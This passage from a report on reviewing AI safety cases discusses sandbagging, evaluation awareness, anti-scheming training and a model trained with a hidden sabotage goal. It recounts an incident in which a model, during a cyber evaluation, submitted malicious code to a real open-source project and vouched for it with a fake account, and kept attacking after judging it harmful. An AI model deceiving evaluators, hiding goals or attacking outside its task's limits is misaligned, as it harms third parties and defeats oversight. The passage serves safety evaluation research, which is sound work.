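The reviewers gave no point estimates for the likelihood ratios because they considered the probabilities too subjective and the pieces of evidence too dependent on each other. The main disputes were also about construct validity and transfer to deployment, which more exact arithmetic wouldn't settle. The invented example supports their caution, since two analysts with the same five passes would report ratios that differ by a factor of almost 800 if one put shared recognition at 0% and the other at 1%. But "weak" could mean a ratio of 1.2 or of 3. Giving the ratio under several stated assumptions, as in the table above, would be more informative without committing the reviewers to one number. The two team members who weighed the evidence found weighing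 it valuable but the outputs "not directly useful".

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments against parts of the safety case. In one, they object to the use of the evaluations because DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, and because the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggests. A model with enough situational awareness to recognise the tests could fail them on purpose, so we would expect a low score both from a model that lacks the ability and from one that hides it. Such a model could do this on both sets of tests, and DeepMind would then lose the protection of having two.

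Another counter-case is that human oversight may not be reliable, because AI systems can work faster than people can check them and many copies can fail in the same way. The last is that safety shouldn't be judged from tests of the product alone, without evidence about the organisation and processes behind it.

The reviewers also looked for cases of severe harm without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a bad code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. That loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so CrowdStrike is the better example. Although both were accidents and don't show how a scheming model would behave,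 they show that one bad change can get past ordinary oversight, which undermines DeepMind's premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth.

The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or meant it as exploratory research. Moderate support for the narrow claims is a respectable research result, but it doesn't justify the broader claim about deployment.

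### Training models not to scheme

A test is harder to interpret when a developer has trained the model to stop the behaviour being tested. The training may remove the behaviour or teach the model to hide it, and the model would pass in either case.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, studied this with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. They counted covert actions, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. They taught the models to read and reason about a set of written rules against deception before acting, and trained them on one kind of covert behaviour. They then ran 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments that other researchers had built separately. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3%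 for o4-mini.

Passes in the separate test environments are much better evidence than passes on the training scenarios, since a model that had only memorised those scenarios would probably have failed the separate tests. But Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) also reports a rise in the share of runs in which the models mentioned being tested, from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini.

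To find out whether this evaluation awareness affects behaviour, the researchers edited o3's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. o3 took covert actions more often when they removed reasoning about being tested and less often when they added it. Awareness therefore causes at least some of the good behaviour.

A rough calculation limits how much of the fall could come from test awareness that the models wrote down. If every run in which the trained o3 mentioned a test would otherwise have ended in a covert action, and both percentages cover the same runs, its covert action rate would be 4.9%, far below the 13% before training. For o4-mini, the rate would be 5.8%, compared with 8.7% before training. Written awareness can't explain the whole fall in either model, though it could explain a larger share in o4-mini. The calculation doesn't limit the possible effect of awareness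 that the models didn't write down.

OpenAI also ran an internal evaluation using conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. The training reduced deception by about half, from 31.4% to 14.2%, whereas it had removed about 97% of covert actions in the main tests. OpenAI warns against comparing the two directly because the methods differ, and doesn't fully understand why the reduction was smaller. We would expect a smaller effect in more realistic conversations if awareness of being tested explained part of the main result, but also if the training carried over badly to a different kind of deception.

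The researchers then trained a version of o4-mini with a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor before giving it the anti-scheming training. The anti-scheming training largely suppressed the goal, but with additional red-teaming (a deliberate search for failures) they still found cases where the model pursued it. Because they knew the model had started out misaligned, the experiment gives some direct evidence of what a misaligned model looks like after such training. Apollo Research notes that they didn't make the model resist the training, and doing so might have made the goal harder to suppress.

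### The Mythos 5 incident

In the tests described in the last section, run in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic says the safeguards it uses on general-release models to block cyberattacks were off.

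Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) describes the worst run. Mythos 5 had to break into a small test network, but the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route. After trying permitted methods, it submitted malicious code to a public software project run by unrelated developers and used a fake account to vouch for it. The developers rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

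AISI then investigated whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought the developers were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from the point just before the model submitted the code. They edited the model's summary of its work so far, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the target.

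After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack in every run even after 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (95% Wilson interval 4% to 30%). An evaluator who only asked the model whether the attack was acceptable would have passed it. Such a test measures whether the model can judge the action correctly, not whether it acts on that judgement.

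The gap between answers and actions appeared in six of the seven models in this experiment, but its size depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the developer was real, they saw a clear gap in three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

They also built 100 fully simulated cybersecurity scenarios to see how common such attacks are. For each model, the table gives the share of runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it didn't.

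| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

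The two zeros at the bottom don't mean the same thing. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work, so GPT-5.5 might well attack in an easier scenario.

Newer Anthropic models attacked far less often than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised the evaluation. Both causes could be at work. A reviewer needs to know how much of the drop each one explains, and neither organisation has measured that.

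The case that models are aware of being tested is fairly strong. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of the simulated runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 said it was an alignment test 45% of the time. A model can evidently work out much more about its situation than it writes unprompted.

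Anthropic's own experiments give some support to the training explanation. Anthropic replayed the transcript of the worst run from various points, without real internet access. Bot Mutiny reports that in replays from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and newer models between 0% and 13%. But the newer models were continuing another model's work, which might have affected their behavior, and the replays don't help rule out awareness.

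Mythos 5 began the attack in only 13% of early replays after Anthropic edited its reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people, but AISI's 16 edits made no difference. The timing may explain the different results, because AISI made its edits when the model was about to submit the code. In Anthropic's replays from the middle of the attack or later, Mythos 5 stopped only 5% of the time, even when the transcript showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suspects a kind of "momentum". If so, a test that starts with a fresh task could miss failures that appear only after hours of work.

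Models can also suspect that their surroundings are fake without suspecting an alignment test. This could bias the result in the opposite direction, because a model may attack a target that it would leave alone if it thought it was real. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of the simulated runs, so its 32% may overstate how often it would attack real targets. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, since Mythos 5 had wrongly described real people as simulated in the original incident. The attacks were also outside the task's limits whether or not the targets were real.

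### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most direct experiment changes the model's awareness of being tested without changing the model itself, as OpenAI and Apollo Research did with o3. AISI or Anthropic could remove the test-aware reasoning from Opus 5.5 in the simulated scenarios and let it continue. If attacks stayed near zero, that would support the training explanation, but if they rose towards Mythos 5's 60%, awareness was the main reason for the low rate. They could also add test-aware reasoning to Mythos 5 to see whether awareness alone can produce a score as good as the newer models'.

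Editing text doesn't remove a model's awareness of being tested if the model never wrote it down. Researchers with access to the model's internal activations could try to suppress its representation of being in a test. They would need a control in which they disturb the activations by the same amount in an unrelated direction, because the disturbance itself might make the model misbehave.

Another check needs no new runs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model made no attacks in 100 runs and wrote about being tested in 70 of them. The other 30 runs give a 95% upper bound of about 10% on its attack rate when it doesn't write about being tested. This is far below 60%, so written awareness couldn't explain the whole improvement. The comparison is imperfect because the scenarios that tempt a model most may also be the ones it most easily recognises as tests.

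Evaluators can also try to estimate $r$. They could mix test transcripts with real sessions and ask the model which are which. If the model does no better than chance, recognition is probably rare, assuming it tries to answer correctly. If it does well, evaluators could make the tests more realistic and see whether the failure rate rises as recognition falls.

None of this gives the probability that a *misaligned* model passes, which is also needed for the likelihood ratio. To estimate it, evaluators need models they know are misaligned, like the version of o4-mini with the sabotage goal. They could train several such models, including some that try to hide their goals, and count how many pass. They would then have a measurement instead of a guess, though it would apply only to misalignment that resembles what they trained into the models.

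Developers already measure how common it is for models to be aware that they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's system card (its published test report) for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, investigators used interpretability tools to link the model's internal awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. The figure was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. The objection is right, because 43% would hardly weaken the evidence if awareness changed only harmless choices, while even a much lower figure would matter if awareness prevented attacks.

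### Safety scores that track capability

A model can also do better on a safety benchmark simply because it is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this might happen. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71%. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score.

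Two benchmarks that developers use for alignment with human preferences correlated highly with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which an AI judge grades conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena. Their correlations with training compute were almost the same. For comparison, Ren and colleagues found an average correlation of 67.5% among the capability tests themselves. They call it "safetywashing" when gains in capability are presented as progress on safety.

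With only 26 models, these correlations are uncertain. If all 26 entered the calculation, a rough 95% interval for Chatbot Arena runs from 31% to 81%, and the lower end is below 40%, which Ren and colleagues treat as low. The interval should be wider still, because models from one developer tend to resemble each other. A correlation with capabilities is also easy to find in preference benchmarks, since people prefer more competent answers. The result is a good reason to distrust these two benchmarks as measures of alignment, but it is weaker evidence about a test for sabotage.

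An improvement on a safety benchmark can still be valuable when the benchmark correlates highly with capability. A model that makes fewer dangerous mistakes because it understands instructions better is safer in that respect. But the developer can't claim from the higher score alone that its alignment work caused the improvement. To support that claim, it could compare the new score with the score that earlier models' capabilities would predict. Suppose a 10-point gain in capability usually comes with a 6-point gain on the safety benchmark, and a new model gains 10 points in capability and 7 on the benchmark. Alignment work could then explain only the one extra point, and earlier models may well have varied from the usual pattern by more than that.

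Later results suggest another way for capability to raise safety scores. Apollo Research compared early and late versions of a model from an experimental OpenAI run that trained only for capabilities, with no safety training. Written evaluation awareness rose from 2.0% to 20.6% of runs. Since awareness reduced covert actions in o3, a developer could get better scores on scheming tests just by making its models more capable. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, from July 2026, Apollo Research also found that production reinforcement learning makes models more inclined to do whatever they believe their grader rewards.

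Greater capability can also lower safety scores. In AISI's simulated scenarios, the rate of attempted attacks rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues think this might be partly because practical barriers stopped the weaker models. A developer that reported GPT-5.5's 0% as evidence of alignment would have been relying on a limitation that its next models were likely to overcome.

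## Checking how an argument was turned into a confidence figure

A safety case contains many claims, each with its own evidence. To report a single figure, such as 95% confidence that a deployment is safe, the analyst has to combine the confidence levels for each claim. The rule for combining these confidence levels is a modelling choice that can change the result more than the evidence does. A reviewer therefore needs the individual figures as well as the total, and should redo the calculation.

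### Rules for combining confidence

Suppose that a claim is true only if all of its subclaims are true, and that the analyst has confidence $c_i$ in each one. If the subclaims are independent, the confidence in the claim is their product. If they might not be, the analyst can add up the doubts, $d_i=1-c_i$. The probability that at least one subclaim is false can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, so

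$$\text{confidence}\ge\max\left(0,\;1-\sum_i d_i\right)$$

This "sum of doubts" rule, also called the Fréchet lower bound, holds however the subclaims depend on each other. The probability that all the subclaims are true also has an upper limit, which is the probability of the least likely one.

Other arguments use several lines of evidence, any one of which would be enough, so the claim is in doubt only if every line fails. If the lines fail independently, the analyst multiplies the doubts about each line to get the doubt about the claim. If they may share a flaw, the only safe figure is the confidence in the best line. An analyst can also divide an argument by the circumstances a system might face, such as normal use and attack. If exactly one of them will apply, the right figure is the average of the confidence in each circumstance, weighted by how likely that circumstance is.

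Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, apply these rules to three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the subclaims relate | Rule | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All needed, any dependence | Sum of doubts | 55% | 45% |
| All needed, independent | Product | 61.2% | 38.8% |
| All needed, each building on the last | Product of conditional confidences | 76.1% | 23.9% |
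| Different circumstances, equally likely | Average | 85% | 15% |
| Alternative lines, possibly with a shared flaw | Highest figure | 90% | 10% |
| Alternative lines, independent | Product of doubts | 99.7% | 0.3% |

The third row also requires probabilities of 89% for the second subclaim if the first is true and 95% for the third if the first two are true.

The doubt varies by a factor of 150, although the three starting figures stay the same. A reviewer can often rule out some rows by asking whether the claim would still hold if one subclaim were false. If it wouldn't, the confidence can't be higher than 80%, so an average of 85% must be wrong.

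This mistake is easy to make with hazards. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, the confidences for three groups of hazards are 90%, 95% and 80%, and the weighted average is 90.5%. The average is sensible for a single emergency, which will belong to only one group. But a system may face all its hazards over its lifetime, and the probability that it can handle every one of them is at most 80%.

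Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product and the sum of doubts for general use, because both give very low figures for any large argument, whatever its structure. They may be right, but a developer who switched away from these rules between two reports could show a large rise in confidence without any new evidence.

### Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer theory

In a Bayesian network, the analyst specifies how the parts of an argument depend on each other. Each node is an uncertain quantity, and arrows show which nodes influence which. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that influence it. When the analyst enters an observation, software updates the probabilities of the other nodes.

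Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that has passed its tests. An "oracle" decides whether each test result is correct, much as an AI judge grades transcripts. If the specification is wrong, both the program and the oracle are more likely to be wrong, so a pass is weaker evidence than it seems. With their illustrative inputs, correct software passes 98.5% of the time and incorrect software 33%. A pass then gives 99.5% confidence that the software is correct, but the inputs already imply 98.5% confidence before any test, and the likelihood ratio of a pass is only about 3.

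Networks also need many inputs, since a node with five yes-or-no influences needs 32 probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby say they "plucked from the air" the probabilities in their example. They value networks mainly for showing which inputs matter, which is a good use of invented numbers but doesn't justify quoting the 99.5%.

Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor say "I don't know". In one version, the assessor divides a total belief of 1 between "the evidence is sufficient" ($S$), "it is insufficient" ($I$) and "unknown" ($U$). For two independent pieces of evidence, $a$ and $b$, the combined belief in sufficiency is

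$$m(S)=\frac{m_a(S)m_b(S)+m_a(S)m_b(U)+m_a(U)m_b(S)}{1-m_a(S)m_b(I)-m_a(I)m_b(S)}$$

The top line adds up the cases in which at least one piece supports the claim and neither opposes it. The bottom line removes the cases in which the two conflict.

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reproduces an example that combines a fault tree analysis (0.7 sufficient, 0.1 insufficient, 0.2 unknown) with test results (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The combined figures are 0.81 for sufficient and 0.07 for unknown. The fall in the unknown figure depends on the two pieces of evidence being independent. If an analyst entered the fault tree analysis twice by mistake, its sufficient figure would rise from 0.7 to 0.90 and its unknown figure would fall from 0.2 to 0.05 without any new evidence.

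### NASA's counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway of NASA reviewed twelve techniques for calculating confidence in safety arguments. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related approach, and one used weighted averages. For each technique, they first tried to reproduce its inventors' worked example. They then changed the example so that the right answer would be roughly obvious. They kept the inventors' weights and rules where they could, so that nobody could blame a strange result on misuse.

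Graydon and Holloway found implausible results for nine of the twelve. The other three didn't pass the test because two had no worked example that they could reproduce and the third's example was unsuitable for modification.

In several counterexamples, strong evidence hides weak evidence. One system has 21 hazards, and the proof that engineers eliminated one of them is worthless because somebody entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover. Overall sufficiency falls only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the argument still counts as acceptable under the technique.

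Other counterexamples show that the result can depend on how finely the analyst divides the hazards. One technique scores claims from −2 ("strongly unsatisfied") to 2 ("strongly satisfied"). Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with ten hazards. Nine had perfect evidence, and the responsible engineer thought the tenth was probably not under control. The safety claim scored 1.85. When they relabelled the nine well-controlled hazards as one, the score fell to 1.25, although the system and the evidence were the same.

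Bloomfield and Rushby restate the problem in percentages. If a claim has two subclaims with confidences of 95% and 50%, the average is 72.5%. If the analyst splits the stronger subclaim into ten parts and gives each 95%, the average becomes

$$\frac{10\times95\%+50\%}{11}=90.9\%$$

The doubt falls by two-thirds, and all the analyst did was redraw a diagram.

The most striking counterexample concerns a Bayesian network for the claim that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated its hazards. This reasoning works only if the list of hazards is complete. With 99.9% confidence in the list, the network gave 89.996% confidence in safety. Graydon and Holloway then lowered the confidence in the list to 0.1%, which means being almost certain that hazards are missing, and the confidence in safety fell only to 86.404%. (Bloomfield and Rushby misquote the lower input as 0.01%.)

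The confidence that engineers eliminated the listed hazards is 90%. The network behaves as if an incomplete list would still be adequate 96% of the time, so even complete distrust of the list lowers the result by only 3.6 points, to 86.4% (96% of 90%). The network's inventors had called the table behind this "very arbitrary". A reviewer can find such faults in any confidence model by setting one input at a time to nearly 0% and nearly 100% and checking how the total changes.

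Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence that the techniques work and found only two empirical studies. In one, 31 master's students judged short arguments, and the technique's answers differed from theirs by about one step on the rating scale, which is about as much as the students differed from their own earlier answers. That is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same data to set the technique's parameters. In the other, a survey, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a technique would make assessments more accurate.

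### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that most of the counterexamples arise because the techniques apply numbers to arguments that were never sound. In Assurance 2.0, their approach to safety cases, reviewers first check the logic and the evidence, and look for defeaters and resolve them. They calculate confidence only if the argument survives these checks. A case with 0.1% confidence in its hazard list would never reach that stage.

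Their method also separates the subclaims from the side conditions that make the reasoning valid, such as the completeness of the hazard list, and multiplies the confidence in the subclaims by the confidence in those conditions. If confidence in the subclaims is 90%, then 99.9% confidence that the hazard list is complete gives an overall figure of 89.9%, 85% gives 76.5%, and 0.1% gives 0.09%. This fixes the hazard-list problem even if reviewers skip the check for soundness.

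Multiplying by the side condition can be too harsh, however. In another of their examples, testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and a separate code analysis gives 90%, so the product of doubts gives 99.5%. Confidence that the two methods really are independent is 90%, which reduces the total to about 89.6%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, as if extra evidence had done harm. The reason is that multiplication counts the claim as false whenever the side condition fails. But if the methods turn out to share a flaw, the developer still has the 95% from testing, and the total should be at least

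$$0.9\times99.5\%+0.1\times95\%=99.05\%$$

The error is on the cautious side, but the result is no longer a good estimate of how probable the claim is.

The reply is less convincing about weak evidence hidden by an average. A check for soundness will catch a subclaim at 5%, but Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for when a subclaim counts as true. Suppose reviewers let through one subclaim at 70% alongside nineteen at 95%. The weak subclaim lowers the average only from 95% to 93.8%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assigning numbers helps reviewers notice such subclaims. The individual figures do help with this, but the average does not, which is another reason to ask for both.

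They call the splitting example contrived, arguing that if a developer divided one test campaign into ten, each part would deserve less confidence than the whole. That holds for test campaigns but not for hazards. Somebody who is 95% sure that nine hazards are all under control must be at least 95% sure about each one. Setting the weights by risk instead of by the number of subclaims solves the problem. If the original subclaim carries half the weight, its ten parts should share that half, and the average stays at 72.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby define the weights as shares of the risk, but somebody still has to estimate those shares.

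Nobody has yet shown that the method is calibrated, meaning that claims it rates at 95% turn out to be true about 95% of the time, and Bloomfield and Rushby report no test of this. In 2016, Graydon and Holloway suggested three kinds of study: whether different assessors get similar figures from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system get similar figures, and whether systems with higher confidence have fewer accidents. The last would take a long time. Even with 100 completed cases rated at 95%, a calibrated method should produce about five failures and a method that was right only 90% of the time about ten, a difference that could be due to chance. Until such studies exist, the figures are best for comparing parts of one argument, which is one of the main uses Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

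### Confidence in frontier AI cases

Barrett and colleagues tried the older Assurance 2.0 rules on part of their cyber safety case. The claim was that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. It had three subclaims: monitoring would detect the attack within one day, staff would update the safety case within five more days, and the company would shut the system down within one more day. Including side conditions, the argument had seven parts, and they gave each an illustrative confidence. Multiplying the confidences gave about 20%. Adding up the doubt in each part and subtracting the total from 100% gave a negative number, which they rounded up to 0%.

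Reaching 95% overall under either rule would require about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify that much confidence in claims about the future, for example about whether executives would shut down a profitable product. The seven parts were also only a fragment of a full case.

Bloomfield and Rushby later showed that multiplying is the right rule for the three subclaims, because each step starts only after the previous one succeeds. The low figure therefore comes from the inputs, not from an overcautious formula.

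Barrett and colleagues point out that the product rule gives a more thorough case a lower score, because every extra claim adds some doubt. A developer can therefore raise the score by leaving claims out. Omitting the four side conditions here would have raised the product from about 20% to 43%. Averaging has the opposite fault, since an analyst can raise the result by splitting strong claims into several. When a confidence figure rises, the reviewer should compare the old and new diagrams box by box before looking at the evidence.

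Barrett and colleagues tried using language models as the expert panel that produces figures for individual claims. They set up 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with roles such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy gave a probability, received a summary of the others' answers and could revise its own. They repeated this for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation between copies fell below 10 points. The final figure gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed least.

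They first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than Metaculus's human forecasters, even though the humans had more recent information. The panel could have failed this test, so the result is real evidence. But the questions were about public events, and it is unclear whether the result carries over to doubts about a safety case.

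They then asked the panel about eight possible defeaters in the cyber case. The panel gave seven of them a 62% to 73% probability of holding. It gave the eighth, that models might scheme and get around fine-tuning, 19% ± 5%. The ± 5% is the standard deviation over ten reruns of the same panel. It measures only the panel's precision, since the 50 copies share the same training and may all be wrong in the same way.

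The intervals in the Metaculus test have a similar problem. Barrett and colleagues calculated a 95% range around each forecast by treating the forecast as if it rested on ten observations. If they had chosen 100, the ranges would have been about a third as wide.

The combining rule matters far more here than the scatter between reruns. The chance that none of the eight defeaters holds is about 0.03% if they are independent, but could be as high as 27% if they tend to hold or fail together.

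Barrett and colleagues conclude that calculating confidence is difficult but that attempting it improves the safety case. The improvement is plausible, because people must notice an assumption before they can put a number on it. This is a reason to do the exercise, but not a reason to trust the overall confidence figure it produces.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Some arguments produce a risk instead of a confidence, such as "one in a million per year". That figure is the risk if the argument is sound. Let $P(\text{ok})$ be the probability that it is sound, $R(\text{ok})$ the risk in that case, and $R(\text{not ok})$ the risk if the argument has a serious flaw. Harm must occur under one condition or the other, so the total risk is

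$$R=P(\text{harm and ok})+P(\text{harm and not ok})$$

By the definition of conditional probability, this becomes

$$R=P(\text{ok})R(\text{ok})+(1-P(\text{ok}))R(\text{not ok})$$

Suppose, as an illustration, that the calculated risk is one in a million, the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. Then

$$R=0.99\times10^{-6}+0.01\times0.01\approx1.01\times10^{-4}$$

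or about one in 10,000. This is a hundred times the calculated risk, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. If the developer refines the calculation until it gives one in a billion, the total falls by only 1%. If it halves the chance of a flaw, the total falls by half. The calculated figure would make up most of the total only if the reviewer were more than 99.99% sure of the argument.

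Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this formula for refining a risk estimate. It was already central to *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), which studied claims that particle colliders and other hazards were extremely unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The paper distinguishes three ways an argument can fail. The background theory may be inadequate, the model built from it may leave out something important, or the calculation may contain a mistake.

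They also looked for data on how often this happens. One estimate was that 0.1% to 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Neither figure measures how often safety arguments fail, since many copying errors are harmless and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. But both make a one-in-a-million chance of a flaw hard to believe. AI developers could collect more relevant data by counting how often they have had to correct their own published safety arguments.

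$R(\text{not ok})$ is even harder to estimate. A flawed argument doesn't make a system dangerous, so $R(\text{not ok})$ should be the risk the reviewer would assign without the argument. In the illustration, lowering this risk from 1% to 0.01% reduces the total to two in a million, and raising it to 10% increases the total to one in 1,000. A reviewer should publish the range instead of choosing one value.

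One objection is that a possible flaw could mean the true risk is lower as well as higher. Ord and colleagues agree that this holds in general, but a calculated risk close to zero can't fall much further. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so the correction never ends. They suggest finding a second, independent argument for the same conclusion. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk in the illustration drops to about two in a million. But a 0.1% chance of a flaw common to both would raise the total to about 12 in a million.

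Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at CERN, objected that one could apply a one-in-1,000 chance of error "to everything", according to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*. Ord replied that the analysis was meant only for threats to humanity's existence, where nobody could repair the damage. That explains when the correction is worth making, but Mangano's complaint still applies if the assessor has no basis for $R(\text{not ok})$. The complaint matters less for AI because, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out, the probabilities of disaster that people put forward are far from tiny.

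### Proofs about a model of the world

Some researchers want to replace test-based arguments with mathematical guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check.

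They argue that tests can't provide this kind of assurance, partly because conditions change. For example, a self-driving car might complete a million miles safely, but human drivers could then get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

By their definition, the guarantee holds "with respect to the world model". In the formula, a proof can make $R(\text{ok})$ tiny, and checking the proof with software almost eliminates mistakes in the calculation. Neither the proof nor the check reduces the chance that the world model or the specification is wrong. In the self-driving example, a proof based on a world model in which human drivers never change their habits would fail for the same reason as the road test.

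Suppose, with invented figures, that a proof limits the chance of a serious accident to one in a billion. A reviewer thinks there is a 2% chance that the world model leaves out something important and a 1% chance that the specification misses a serious harm, and estimates a 5% chance of a serious accident if either flaw is present. The total risk is then about 0.15%, or one in 670. To bring it down to one in a million, the reviewer would need to put the combined chance of the two flaws at no more than one in 50,000. If a developer announced that it had improved the proof's bound from one in a million to one in a billion, the total risk would have barely changed.

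Dalrymple and colleagues know that the world model is the difficult part. They want it to include every effect relevant to safety and to err on the side of caution, and they allow a range of world models instead of one. Using several models accounts for disagreement among them, but not for effects that all of them omit. They draw a comparison with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. But engineers could check that theory against the record of which bridges collapsed, and nobody has a comparable record for models of how advanced AI affects the world.

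Later work suggests that this is still the main obstacle. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its priorities but acknowledges that they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models from experience, in a form that allows formal analysis and has a measurable error. Measuring that error would be real progress, because the result could turn out badly and would give a reviewer evidence about $P(\text{ok})$, though only for the conditions in which it was measured. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and concludes that safety can't be inferred from predictive accuracy alone, since errors can also enter through memory, planning, carrying out actions and later updates.

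Every world model contains simplifications, so the task is to find the ones that matter. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* recommends listing a safety case's idealisations and asking whether each is "true enough" for the decision. This is easier for narrow guarantees. Proving that an agent's software can't write to a monitor's log files requires a model of one computer system, which engineers can inspect and attack, whereas proving that the agent will never cause serious harm requires a model of everyone and everything it might affect.

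## Rerunning a risk model with other defensible choices

Some risk estimates come from calculations with dozens of inputs and a simulation. The final figure doesn't show which choices in the calculation produced it, so the reviewer has to change those choices and rerun the calculation.

### How quantitative risk models work

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build such a model. The model calculates risk by multiplying three quantities: how often somebody sets off a harmful sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to run to its end, and how much harm it then does. For deliberate misuse, the paper splits the first quantity into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year.

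The analysts start by choosing scenarios. In cybersecurity, their lists of attackers, targets and types of attack allow 560 combinations, and they keep only the most realistic and important ones. They break each scenario into steps, such as gaining access to a network and then running malicious code on it. They then estimate every quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI, mostly from incident reports and historical rates.

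Next, they ask experts what AI would change, for example how likely a criminal group would be to complete a step if it had a language model that could solve one particular benchmark task but nothing harder. The answers for about five tasks of increasing difficulty give a curve that converts benchmark performance into a probability. Finally, the analysts put all the estimates into a Bayesian network and run a Monte Carlo simulation to get a distribution for the harm.

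The model's evidence comes from historical records and benchmark scores. Experts use their judgement to set the curve that converts a score into a probability, and the analysts choose the scenarios, network structure and distribution shapes. A new benchmark score could have come out differently, so it passes the first test of real narrowing. But it only moves the estimate along the experts' curve, and collecting more benchmark scores can't establish whether that curve is right.

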